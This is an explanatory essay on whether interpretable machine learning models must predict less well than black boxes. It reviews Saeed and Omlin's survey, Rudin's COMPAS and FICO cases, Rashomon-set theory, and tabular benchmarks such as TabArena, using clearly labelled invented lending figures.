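# The trade-off between model interpretability and predictive performance

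## What the trade-off is and how Saeed and Omlin state it

The trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance is the claim that a machine learning model people can understand must predict less well than one they cannot. If the claim is right, anyone who wants to follow how a computer reached its prediction must accept more mistakes. If it is wrong, many organisations put up with opaque models for no benefit.

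A lender deciding who gets a loan has records of past borrowers, with columns for income, age, existing debt and whether the person repaid. Researchers call data like these, where every column has a meaning, tabular data. The lender could use them to build a one-page table that adds points for a steady job and subtracts points for a missed payment, then approve anyone above a set total. A loan officer could work out the score by hand and show a rejected applicant which lines led to the rejection. Or the lender could train a program that adds up the outputs of a thousand small decision trees. Nobody can follow that sum, but the program might identify a few more of the people who will not repay. The debate is about whether it does, and how many more.

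### The models involved

The points table is an interpretable model, which *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what is known about the domain. The thousand trees are a black box. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses that term both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one whose owner keeps it secret. Only the complicated kind matters to the trade-off, because publishing a secret formula would not change its predictions.

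A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished model's behaviour that a separate method produces. An example is "your existing debt was the main reason for the refusal". The explanation may not match what the model computes.

Linear models and decision trees come up often in this debate. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so the lender's points table is a linear model with whole-number weights. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. A decision tree is easy to read if it has six leaves but not if it has six hundred.

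A generalized additive model, or GAM, extends the linear model by learning a curve for each input instead of a single weight, then adding up the heights of the curves. For example, the predicted risk of default can fall steeply with age until 30 and then level off, and the lender can plot that curve. A plain GAM cannot let the effect of one input depend on another, so it cannot learn that debt matters more for people without a steady job. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a modern GAM that can include a few pairs of inputs that interact in this way. It learns its curves by boosting, which builds a model in many small steps, each correcting some of the error left by the steps before it. Boosted trees are also built this way, but each small tree can combine several inputs, and the finished model sums hundreds or thousands of trees. XGBoost and CatBoost are common versions.

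### What Saeed and Omlin say

Waddah Saeed and Christian Omlin, of the University of Agder in Norway, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys, to collect the open problems of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Their paper, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), sorts these problems into 39 challenges. The trade-off is one of them and gets three short paragraphs. According to the paper's table, five of the 58 papers raise it, while 23 call for more formal definitions.

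Saeed and Omlin write that the belief that complicated models give more accurate results is "not necessarily correct". It can fail when the data are structured and the features (the input columns) are meaningful. They credit this to Rudin. They then give conditions under which the belief can hold, closely following Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues' 2019 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The function to be learned has to be complex, the data have to spread widely over the possible values of each variable, and there has to be enough data to train a complex model. On this account, the trade-off becomes visible only when all three conditions hold. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give industrial data from a tightly controlled physical process as a case where the conditions fail. The variables there move together and the records cover only a small part of what could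 happen, so extra complexity makes the problem harder to solve.

This claim is much weaker than the popular one, but more useful because someone could test it. However, it is not applied consistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say without qualification in their introduction that a trade-off between performance and transparency exists, and Saeed and Omlin elsewhere call it "common".

Saeed and Omlin next suggest that explanation methods could reduce the trade-off. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so it has no effect on predictive accuracy, as Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable machine learning*. A lender that adds explanations to its boosted trees makes as many mistakes as before. The explanations may change how much people understand, but that depends on whether they are faithful to the model. Rudin argues that they cannot be entirely faithful,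 since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model in one case in ten. Saeed and Omlin mention a similar difficulty, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call the approximation dilemma, that an explanation must be simple enough for its audience without oversimplifying the model's essential features. How far explanations can reduce the trade-off depends on that dilemma, though Saeed and Omlin treat the two as separate points.

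Saeed and Omlin also ask what determines the trade-off and who determines it, a question they take from a 2018 paper on healthcare. In that paper, Ahmad, Teredesai and Eckert want developers to discuss the choice with end-users, so that people know the risks of both misclassification and opacity. In the lending example, the lender loses money on bad loans and the applicant gets a refusal nobody can explain, so the two may not choose the same model.

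Saeed and Omlin also cite Danilevsky and colleagues, who warn in a survey of language processing that the trade-off cannot be studied without standard measures of explanation quality. That seems too strong. Prediction error already has good measures, and once researchers agree which models count as interpretable, they can compare errors without scoring any explanation. Longo and colleagues propose avoiding the trade-off with models that are transparent from creation to use, can explain single predictions as well as their overall behaviour, and describe what they have learned in natural language. Saeed and Omlin name no model that does this.

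Nearly every statement in the passage reports someone else's view, and it gives no dataset, error rate, or estimate of how much predictive performance is lost when there is a trade-off. This is normal for a survey of surveys, but it means that Saeed and Omlin should be cited as evidence that the question was unsettled, not as evidence for or against the trade-off.

### The DARPA chart

The fifth paper in Saeed and Omlin's table is by David Gunning and others. Gunning managed the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and that programme produced the standard picture of the trade-off.

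The programme's call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. A slide in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, from the briefing for prospective bidders held the day after the call came out, plots the learning techniques of the day by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees are at the explainable but inaccurate end. DARPA used the slide to motivate the research, because it wanted to fund methods that would be more explainable while keeping performance high.

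Rudin says the chart comes from the call itself, and objects that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks what experiment could have produced it. A fair test would need comparable algorithms, and we would learn little about interpretability by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Anyone can also create a trade-off by removing parts from a complex model until it gets worse, but people don't build simple models that way in practice.

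DARPA has never really contested that its graph has no data behind it. Gunning's later programme slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence XAI* (2017), label the explainability axis "notional". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call the whole figure a "notional graph" and soften the 2016 wording, saying only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. But the graph spread more widely than the caveat. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues redrew it, labelled "tentative", in the same section where they set out their careful conditions. This doesn't make the trade-off false, but a sketch without data isn't evidence for it.

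### Why the explainability axis has no units

Nobody has found a single scale for interpretability, and Rudin thinks there cannot be one, because what makes a model understandable depends on the domain. It also depends on the reader, since a GAM's curves may be obvious to a statistician but meaningless to a loan applicant. Gunning and Aha conclude that researchers have to test explanations on people, by measuring whether users are satisfied, can predict what the system will do, and perform their own task better.

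Such experiments are slow, so most researchers count something instead: the rules in a list, the variables in a linear model, the leaves in a tree. The count can go straight into training. Rudin describes a method that searches for the model with the smallest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ is the price of one more rule, term or leaf. With λ at 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

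Counts are a convenient but crude measure of interpretability. They don't reflect whether the variables mean anything to the reader, and they can't be compared across types of model, since nobody knows how many leaves of a decision tree equal one curve. So a measured accuracy gap, meaning the difference in error between the best interpretable model and the best model of any kind, always depends on what the researchers agreed to call interpretable.

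### Three comparisons under one name

People who argue about the trade-off often compare different things. Some compare the best models that could exist, others the models a computer learns from limited data, and others the outcomes of whole projects.

For the best possible models, there is a small theorem. Let $F$ be the set of all models under consideration, let $F_{int}$ be the interpretable ones among them, and let $R(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the whole population. Then

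$$\min_{f \in F_{int}} R(f) \;\geq\; \min_{f \in F} R(f)$$

because every model in $F_{int}$ is also in $F$, so the wider search can always pick it. A restriction never improves the best achievable error. But the two sides can be equal, and the theorem is silent on how often they are.

Here is a made-up case. A lender's applicants fall into four groups of equal size.

| Applicants (invented figures) | Share who default |
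|---|---|
| Steady job, small debt | 10% |
| Steady job, large debt | 20% |
| No steady job, small debt | 20% |
| No steady job, large debt | 70% |

The best any model can do with these two facts is to predict default for the last group and repayment for everyone else. It is then wrong about 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the people in the four groups, or 20% overall. Suppose "interpretable" means a tree with a single question. Among people without a steady job, 45% default, so the best guess for them is still repayment, and the same is true of people with large debts. The best one-question tree therefore predicts that everybody repays and is wrong 30% of the time, which makes the accuracy gap ten percentage points. A second question closes the gap. The remaining 20% error is noise that no model using these two facts can remove, however complicated it is.

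In practice nobody gets to pick the best possible model. A computer learns one from the records available, and a flexible model can fit accidents in those records that will not recur, which is called overfitting. Write $e$ for the extra error that comes from learning on limited data. The difference between the two learned models is then

$$\left(\min_{F_{int}} R - \min_{F} R\right) + \left(e_{int} - e_{F}\right)$$

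The first bracket is never negative. The second often is, since a smaller set of models leaves less room for overfitting. Whichever is larger decides the winner. More invented figures show the order reversing:

| Invented error rates | One-page model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 22% | 20% |
| Learned from 500 loans | 23% | 26% |
| Learned from 500,000 loans | 22% | 20.5% |

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, also treat interpretability as a constraint on learning, and work through the cases in which a trade-off does or does not appear. The conditions of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues fit the formula too, because a complex function makes the first bracket large and plentiful data shrink the second. Murdoch and colleagues add that limiting a model to a few variables can raise its accuracy if the truth depends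 on only a few. A badly chosen restriction does not have this benefit. However, a competent engineer limits the size and number of the boosted trees when data are scarce, so the 26% in the table may be due more to careless tuning than to black boxes themselves.

Rudin cares most about the comparison over a whole project, in which people look at what a model has learned, notice that a column is wrong or that an assumption does not hold, fix it and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. She argues that in such cases interpretability raises accuracy rather than lowering it.

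That is a good reason to build an interpretable model during the project but a weaker reason to deploy one, because the team could use the interpretable model to repair its data and then train boosted trees on the repaired data. Whether the boosted trees would predict better depends on the task, and the team can only find out by comparing the two models' error rates on the repaired data.

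## Rudin's case: reported applications and the theory of many good models

Rudin's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. She calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability, which leaves room for one in some cases. Her main claim is that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful variables, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than a short rule list or a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability). She is also writing about high-stakes decisions such as bail, medical care and loans. She accepts that some decisions of this kind may need a complete black box, but says she has not yet come across one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) goes further and tells readers that they can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks, but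 the evidence for this broader claim is much weaker.

### Why Rudin rejects explanations of black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never match its black box everywhere. She also warns that even near-perfect agreement can mislead, because the explanation may reach the same predictions from different variables.

Her example is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this doesn't follow. COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model can use race to approximate their non-linear effects. The approximation therefore doesn't show whether COMPAS uses race.

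### The power grid and the credit competition

Rudin came to her view while working on the New York power-grid project, which she joined in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that boosting and other complex methods never improved on logistic regression. The power engineers could also read the logistic regression, and their comments exposed errors in the dataset and helped the team refine the problem. So, at least in this project, repairing the data did not make the complex models perform better than the simple one. However, she gives no error rates, so readers cannot check how close the models were in performance.

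The credit case has numbers. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, later compared several methods on the competition's 23 variables:

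| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The last model, the interpretable one, scores each category of variables, such as late payments, with its own small model and uses another to combine the scores. Its lead is too small to mean much, since each method's accuracy varied by about two or three points across the ten test sets. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. This comparison is better evidence than the power grid example because it tests both kinds of model on the same data, but it covers only one dataset, and Rudin's group built the most accurate model.

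### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model is:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
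4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list has three rules, plus a default in the last line. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data, though she doesn't give the rates.

CORELS applies Rudin's formula of training error plus λ times model size, and counts size in rules. With made-up figures, the calculation looks like this:

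| Rules | Invented training error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.390 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 33% | **0.360** | 0.336 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 0.365 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.410 | **0.330** |

At λ = 0.01 the three-rule list scores better, because a fourth rule reduces error by half a percentage point but adds a full point to the penalty. At λ = 0.002 the ten-rule list scores better. So whoever sets λ decides how much extra training error to accept for a shorter list. Only testing on new data can show whether the longer list's two-point advantage is real or comes from overfitting.

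Older methods add rules or branches one at a time and never revise the early ones. According to Rudin, the resulting models can have 200 conditions where five would do. These methods also make the trade-off hard to study, because when a small model does badly, nobody can tell whether every small model is bad or the algorithm missed the good ones. CORELS settles this question for rule lists by proving that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total of training error and length penalty.

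But COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity helps. Experts designed it from surveys, without using a standard machine-learning algorithm. It is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin herself says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts can get the same accuracy from a free, public formula, which is a good argument against paying for a secret one. It doesn't show that boosted trees would do no better than three rules. The relevant evidence on that question comes from two other studies Rudin cites, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many types of crime.

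The length of COMPAS may also do harm by introducing typing mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. A benchmark on clean data would not measure this harm.

### Breiman's two claims

Rudin also explains why simple models should do well in general, which a few applications cannot show. Her explanation starts with a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped create CART, the standard decision-tree method introduced in 1984, and later invented random forests. Breiman claimed that many datasets allow many different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. He also claimed that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and called the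 resulting conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

The FICO data show the Rashomon effect. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling the share of available credit that a person was using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but left the additive risk model's loss unchanged. The two models were about equally accurate, but only logistic regression depended heavily on that variable.

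Rudin accepts Breiman's first claim and uses it to argue against the second. She thinks he saw a trade-off because by simple models he meant linear models and CART trees. Her simple models include GAMs and trees that modern algorithms have optimised as a whole. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but the B was for CART, which cannot search for the best whole tree.

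One commentator at the time, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this result was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

### From many good models to a simple one

Let $\hat{R}(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the training data and $F$ the set of all models under consideration. The Rashomon set is

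$$S_\theta = \{ f \in F : \hat{R}(f) \leq \min_{g \in F} \hat{R}(g) + \theta \}$$

If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models that belong to the set, or $|S_\theta| / |F|$ when $F$ is finite.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. The argument has four steps:

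1. Take a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as deep trees and shallow trees.
2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance δ, where distance measures how much their predictions differ.
3. Assume that the loss changes smoothly, so that models with similar predictions have similar errors.
4. Pack the Rashomon set with as many separate balls of radius δ as will fit. Each ball contains a simple model, and every model in the ball is accurate. If 50 balls fit, there are at least 50 accurate simple models.

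The argument depends mostly on the second step. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and that neighbour is nearly as accurate even if the Rashomon set is tiny. A large set gives people more simple models to choose from, but the accuracy gap depends on δ. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets people use in practice.

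Semenova and colleagues also prove a version without the closeness assumption, in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% are good. Then a sample of 526 has a 99% chance of containing a model whose training error is close to the best error that any complex model could achieve. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. They call this example artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

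To test the theory on real data, they ran five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on each of 38 classification datasets from a public repository. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with θ set to five percentage points. When the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed similarly and did about as well on new data as on the training data. Their performance was sometimes similar and sometimes very different when the ratio was small, so a small ratio did not predict either result.

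These results have two weaknesses. "Similarly" means within about five percentage points, and a lender would not consider error rates five points apart equivalent. A "large" ratio means about $10^{-37}$%. With so few good models, the random-sample theorem would need a simple class of more than $10^{39}$ models, so it cannot explain why the simple algorithms did well. They must have done well because simple models lie close to complex ones, which the experiment didn't measure.

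### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many datasets have many good models because their outcomes are noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on whether he finds a job, which the data don't record.

Their explanation of how noise leads to simple models also has four steps. First, noise makes each model's measured error less certain. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and someone then flips a quarter of the labels at random, its error rate rises to 30%, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Second, the higher variance widens the possible gap between error on the training data and error on new data. Third, the analyst notices this gap when testing on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models. Fourth, good models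 make up a larger share of the simpler class, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

The second step is a mathematical bound, and the third depends on what analysts do. Semenova and colleagues simulated the analyst on four datasets by using held-out data to choose the depth of a CART tree, and the chosen depth fell as they added noise. For the fourth step, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratio fell as the models became more complex. They also proved this for decision trees, assuming that the leaves of good trees are right by a clear margin and that some of the variables are useless. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

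Simple arithmetic accounts for part of that last result. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model with error $e$ ends up with error

$$e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)e$$

so the difference between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. With a quarter of the labels flipped, errors of 10% and 14% become 30% and 32%, and a four-point gap becomes a two-point gap. More models then fall within a fixed margin of the best. But the gap does not reach zero while ρ is below one half, and the better model is still better.

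The part of the bound that grows with variance is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so a hundred times more data makes it about ten times smaller. Noise is therefore a strong reason to expect simple models to perform better on a few hundred records, but a weaker one on several million.

### Problems without noise

Rudin now divides machine learning problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. In a noisy problem, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, while in a non-noisy problem the inputs determine the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She grants that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she considers non-noisy, but says they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

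This concession makes her position easier to test. But noise alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Rudin and colleagues note that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has little noise and yet almost any method does well on it, because the digits are easy to tell apart. Predicting the next word in a text is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, since the same opening words can continue in many ways, yet complex networks dominate it. Her older condition, that each variable should mean something by itself, fits these cases better. A person's number of prior arrests is much more informative by itself than a single word or pixel.

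The distinction does explain why post-hoc explanations have their own trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A trained black box always gives the same output for the same input, so its predictions contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that a simple model trained to imitate those predictions will generally lose accuracy, even when a simple model trained on the real outcomes would not.

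### Objections to Rudin's case

An accurate simple model may exist that no one can find. Rudin admits that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, and that checking every rule list for even a fairly small dataset might take until the end of the universe. Experts also have to decide what interpretable means for their problem, and many organisations lack analysts trained to build such models. She replies that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time and computing cost less than a flawed model, and that the algorithms have improved. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, and a newer algorithm found the seven-leaf FICO tree in 8.1 seconds. Her reply answers the computing objection well for tabular data of moderate size, but it doesn't address the shortage of trained analysts.

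A harder objection is that Rudin's applications are not a representative sample. She has worked on many without needing a black box, but she chose them, most involved noisy tabular data, and she is one of the world's leading experts at building interpretable models. Her record shows that such models can match black boxes in several important fields, but not how often they do.

Her claim also depends on what counts as interpretable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, meaning how few parts a model has, particularly for very small models. They deny only a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and they let each field define interpretability for itself. That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute,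 because people can relax the definition until an accurate model qualifies.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that patients are better served by proof that a system is accurate and reliable than by an account of its reasoning. He argued that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

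Rudin would reply that measured accuracy can mislead. She cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which showed the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. Such a network can fail at a hospital with different equipment. Testing it there would reveal the failure, so the example supports careful testing as much as interpretability. London's argument matters most when the black box really is more accurate, and Rudin mainly argues that on medical records and similar data it usually isn't.

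### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. This would probably rule out selling COMPAS. Companies could no longer charge for each prediction if the formula were public, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum instead. She concedes that too broad a rule could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help. A regulator would also have to define "the same level", and a margin of five percentage points would ban many more black boxes than one of half a point.

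Rudin and colleagues have since argued that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

Her weaker proposal would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would produce measurements the debate lacks without banning any models. But a company selling a black box has an incentive to build a bad interpretable model for comparison. Rudin complains that researchers already do something similar when they tune their rivals' methods carelessly. She expects the risk of public criticism to keep companies honest, but that only works if outsiders can get the data and try to build a better interpretable model.

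## Comparisons on tabular datasets

Benchmark studies already do much of what Rudin asks of companies, since they run interpretable models and black boxes on the same data and publish both scores. They also use many datasets, so a researcher can't base a conclusion on one application where a favourite method did well. But the gap in performance between the two kinds of model depends heavily on which models the researchers include.

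The view that the gap is usually small is an old one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a widely used public collection of datasets. He concluded that people should often prefer the simple model. The remaining difference might still matter at scale, for example to a lender with a million customers.

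### GAMs against common black boxes

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search for good settings for every model, and judged how readable each GAM's plots were. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. In an earlier study, summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, several of the same researchers compared five GAMs with six other models on 12 datasets and called modern GAMs "technically equivalent" to black boxes.

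"No strict trade-off" is the safer wording because it means only that black boxes don't always win. They may still win more often than they lose, and twenty datasets are too few to tell. If a black box beats a GAM on two-thirds of datasets generally, it should win on about 13 of the 20. But a fair coin comes up heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so researchers could easily mistake a real advantage for luck.

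Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, addressed the problem of small numbers by pooling 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks, covering 430 datasets. They modelled how the results varied with sample size, number of inputs and other features, and call the performance trade-off "modest" for many tabular applications. However, the pooled results depend on how each paper tuned its models, and for a long time boosted trees, rather than neural networks, were the strongest black boxes on tabular data.

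### How TabArena scores models

TabArena is a public leaderboard that includes boosted trees, EBMs and linear models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built it by reviewing 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and keeping 51. They excluded duplicates, tables extracted from images, data generated by a formula and datasets never used for a real prediction task. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met their criteria. The 51 datasets they kept have between 500 and 250,000 training rows.

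The study tests most models with default settings and with 200 other randomly chosen settings. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try for it, so Rudin's complaint that researchers tune their rivals' methods carelessly applies less here.

The leaderboard's main score is Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

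$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss, and one with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition.

Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a model that always wins narrowly gets the same rating as one that always wins easily. A score that TabArena calls improvability is more useful for measuring the size of the gap. *Distance from the Best*, a documentation page for the model-ranking tool evaluma, defines it as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset.

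For tasks with two possible outcomes, TabArena measures error as one minus the AUC. In the lending example, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model with an AUC of 0.85 has an error of 0.15. If the best model's error is 21% lower, that model has an error of about 0.12 and an AUC of about 0.88.

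### The gap in October 2026

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint the whole leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, when it had 99 entries. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Distance from best, all 51 | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 949 | 34.6% | 33.1% | 38.8% |
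| Random forest, tuned | 1138 | 23.4% | 25.7% | 16.4% |
| EBM, tuned | 1220 | 21.2% | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1336 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 11.3% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1389 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 10.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network), default | 1957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

Classification means predicting a category, such as default or repayment, and regression means predicting a number, such as a house price.

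XGBoost outperforms EBMs overall, but its lead on classification is small. Across all datasets it leads by 116 rating points, which means it should win about two comparisons in three, and the two models' error bars don't overlap. On classification alone, the lead falls to 72 points, an expected win rate of about 60%, and the error bars overlap. Most of the difference comes from regression, where XGBoost should win about 86% of the time, but the EBM's rating there is very uncertain because there are only 13 regression datasets.

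Suppose that on a classification dataset every model is exactly its average distance from the best. If the EBM has an AUC of 0.85, XGBoost has about 0.854, logistic regression 0.827 and Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network, 0.877. A lender who chose the EBM would give up less than half a point of AUC compared with XGBoost, but nearly three points compared with Kumo-Tabular.

More complex models don't always perform better. The tuned random forest, a black box, has a lower overall rating than the EBM, and XGBoost with default settings scores 1209, about the same as the tuned EBM.

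Logistic regression does much worse than the EBM. Across TabArena's classification datasets, it is further from the best model than even the random forest. This suggests that Rudin's examples, in which logistic regression beat boosted trees on the FICO data and matched them on the power grid, are not typical. Her claim that interpretable models can match boosted trees on tabular data holds up fairly well for the EBM but badly for linear models.

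The table can also overstate the accuracy gap, because the best interpretable model for a task is not always an EBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best on regression. On classification, the ranking was not stable, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A team that tried several interpretable methods on a classification task might therefore do better than one that always used an EBM.

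Billa and colleagues included no black-box models, so their study cannot measure the accuracy gap. They did find an "interpretability tax", which is that methods that search for small models, such as optimal sparse decision trees, take much longer to train. The extra training uses the developer's computing time but does not affect the people the model makes predictions about, and it hardly matters for a model that a lender trains once a quarter.

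TabArena's default entry for a model like the EBM is harder to interpret than a single EBM, because it averages eight copies, each trained on a slightly different part of the data, and so has eight sets of curves. A developer could average the curves into one set and would probably lose little accuracy, but TabArena doesn't test this. It also doesn't test the very small models that Rudin often has in mind, such as a three-rule list. Few people would read even a single EBM if it had 500 curves, although one with 15 fits on a page or two.

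### Pretrained networks and the wider gap

When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena in 2025, boosted trees were still strong contenders, and neural networks without pretraining had only just caught up with them. Pretrained networks did best on the smaller datasets, and by October 2026 they held all the top places.

A pretrained tabular network, also called a tabular foundation model, learns from a vast number of other tables before it sees the user's data. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from a company that makes such networks, describes the method:

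1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It fills in each variable by applying a random function to the variables that cause it, and the result is an artificial table.
2. The network reads some rows of the table with their answers and predicts the answers for the other rows.
3. Training adjusts the network to make those predictions better, then moves on to new tables.
4. When a user supplies a real table, the network reads the rows with known answers and predicts the rest in a single pass, with no further training.

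Cheng and colleagues follow a training recipe whose first stage uses 32 million tables, in 500,000 steps of 64 tables each. The finished network is opaque. Neuralk-AI's larger open model has 213 million parameters, and each prediction depends on both those parameters and all the rows given to the model as input.

Pretraining weakens one of the best arguments for simple models, which is that flexible models overfit small datasets. A pretrained network is very flexible, but it has already learned what tables tend to look like, so a few hundred rows may be enough for it to find the right pattern. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tested 13 models on 19 datasets in October 2026, and pretrained networks took the top nine places on datasets of 1,000 rows or fewer. On the small datasets with only numeric columns, the best network had an average AUC of 93.7%, compared with 91.2% for logistic regression.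 These averages are rough, because splitting 19 datasets by size and type leaves only a handful in each group, but simple models did worse even on small datasets, where they should do best.

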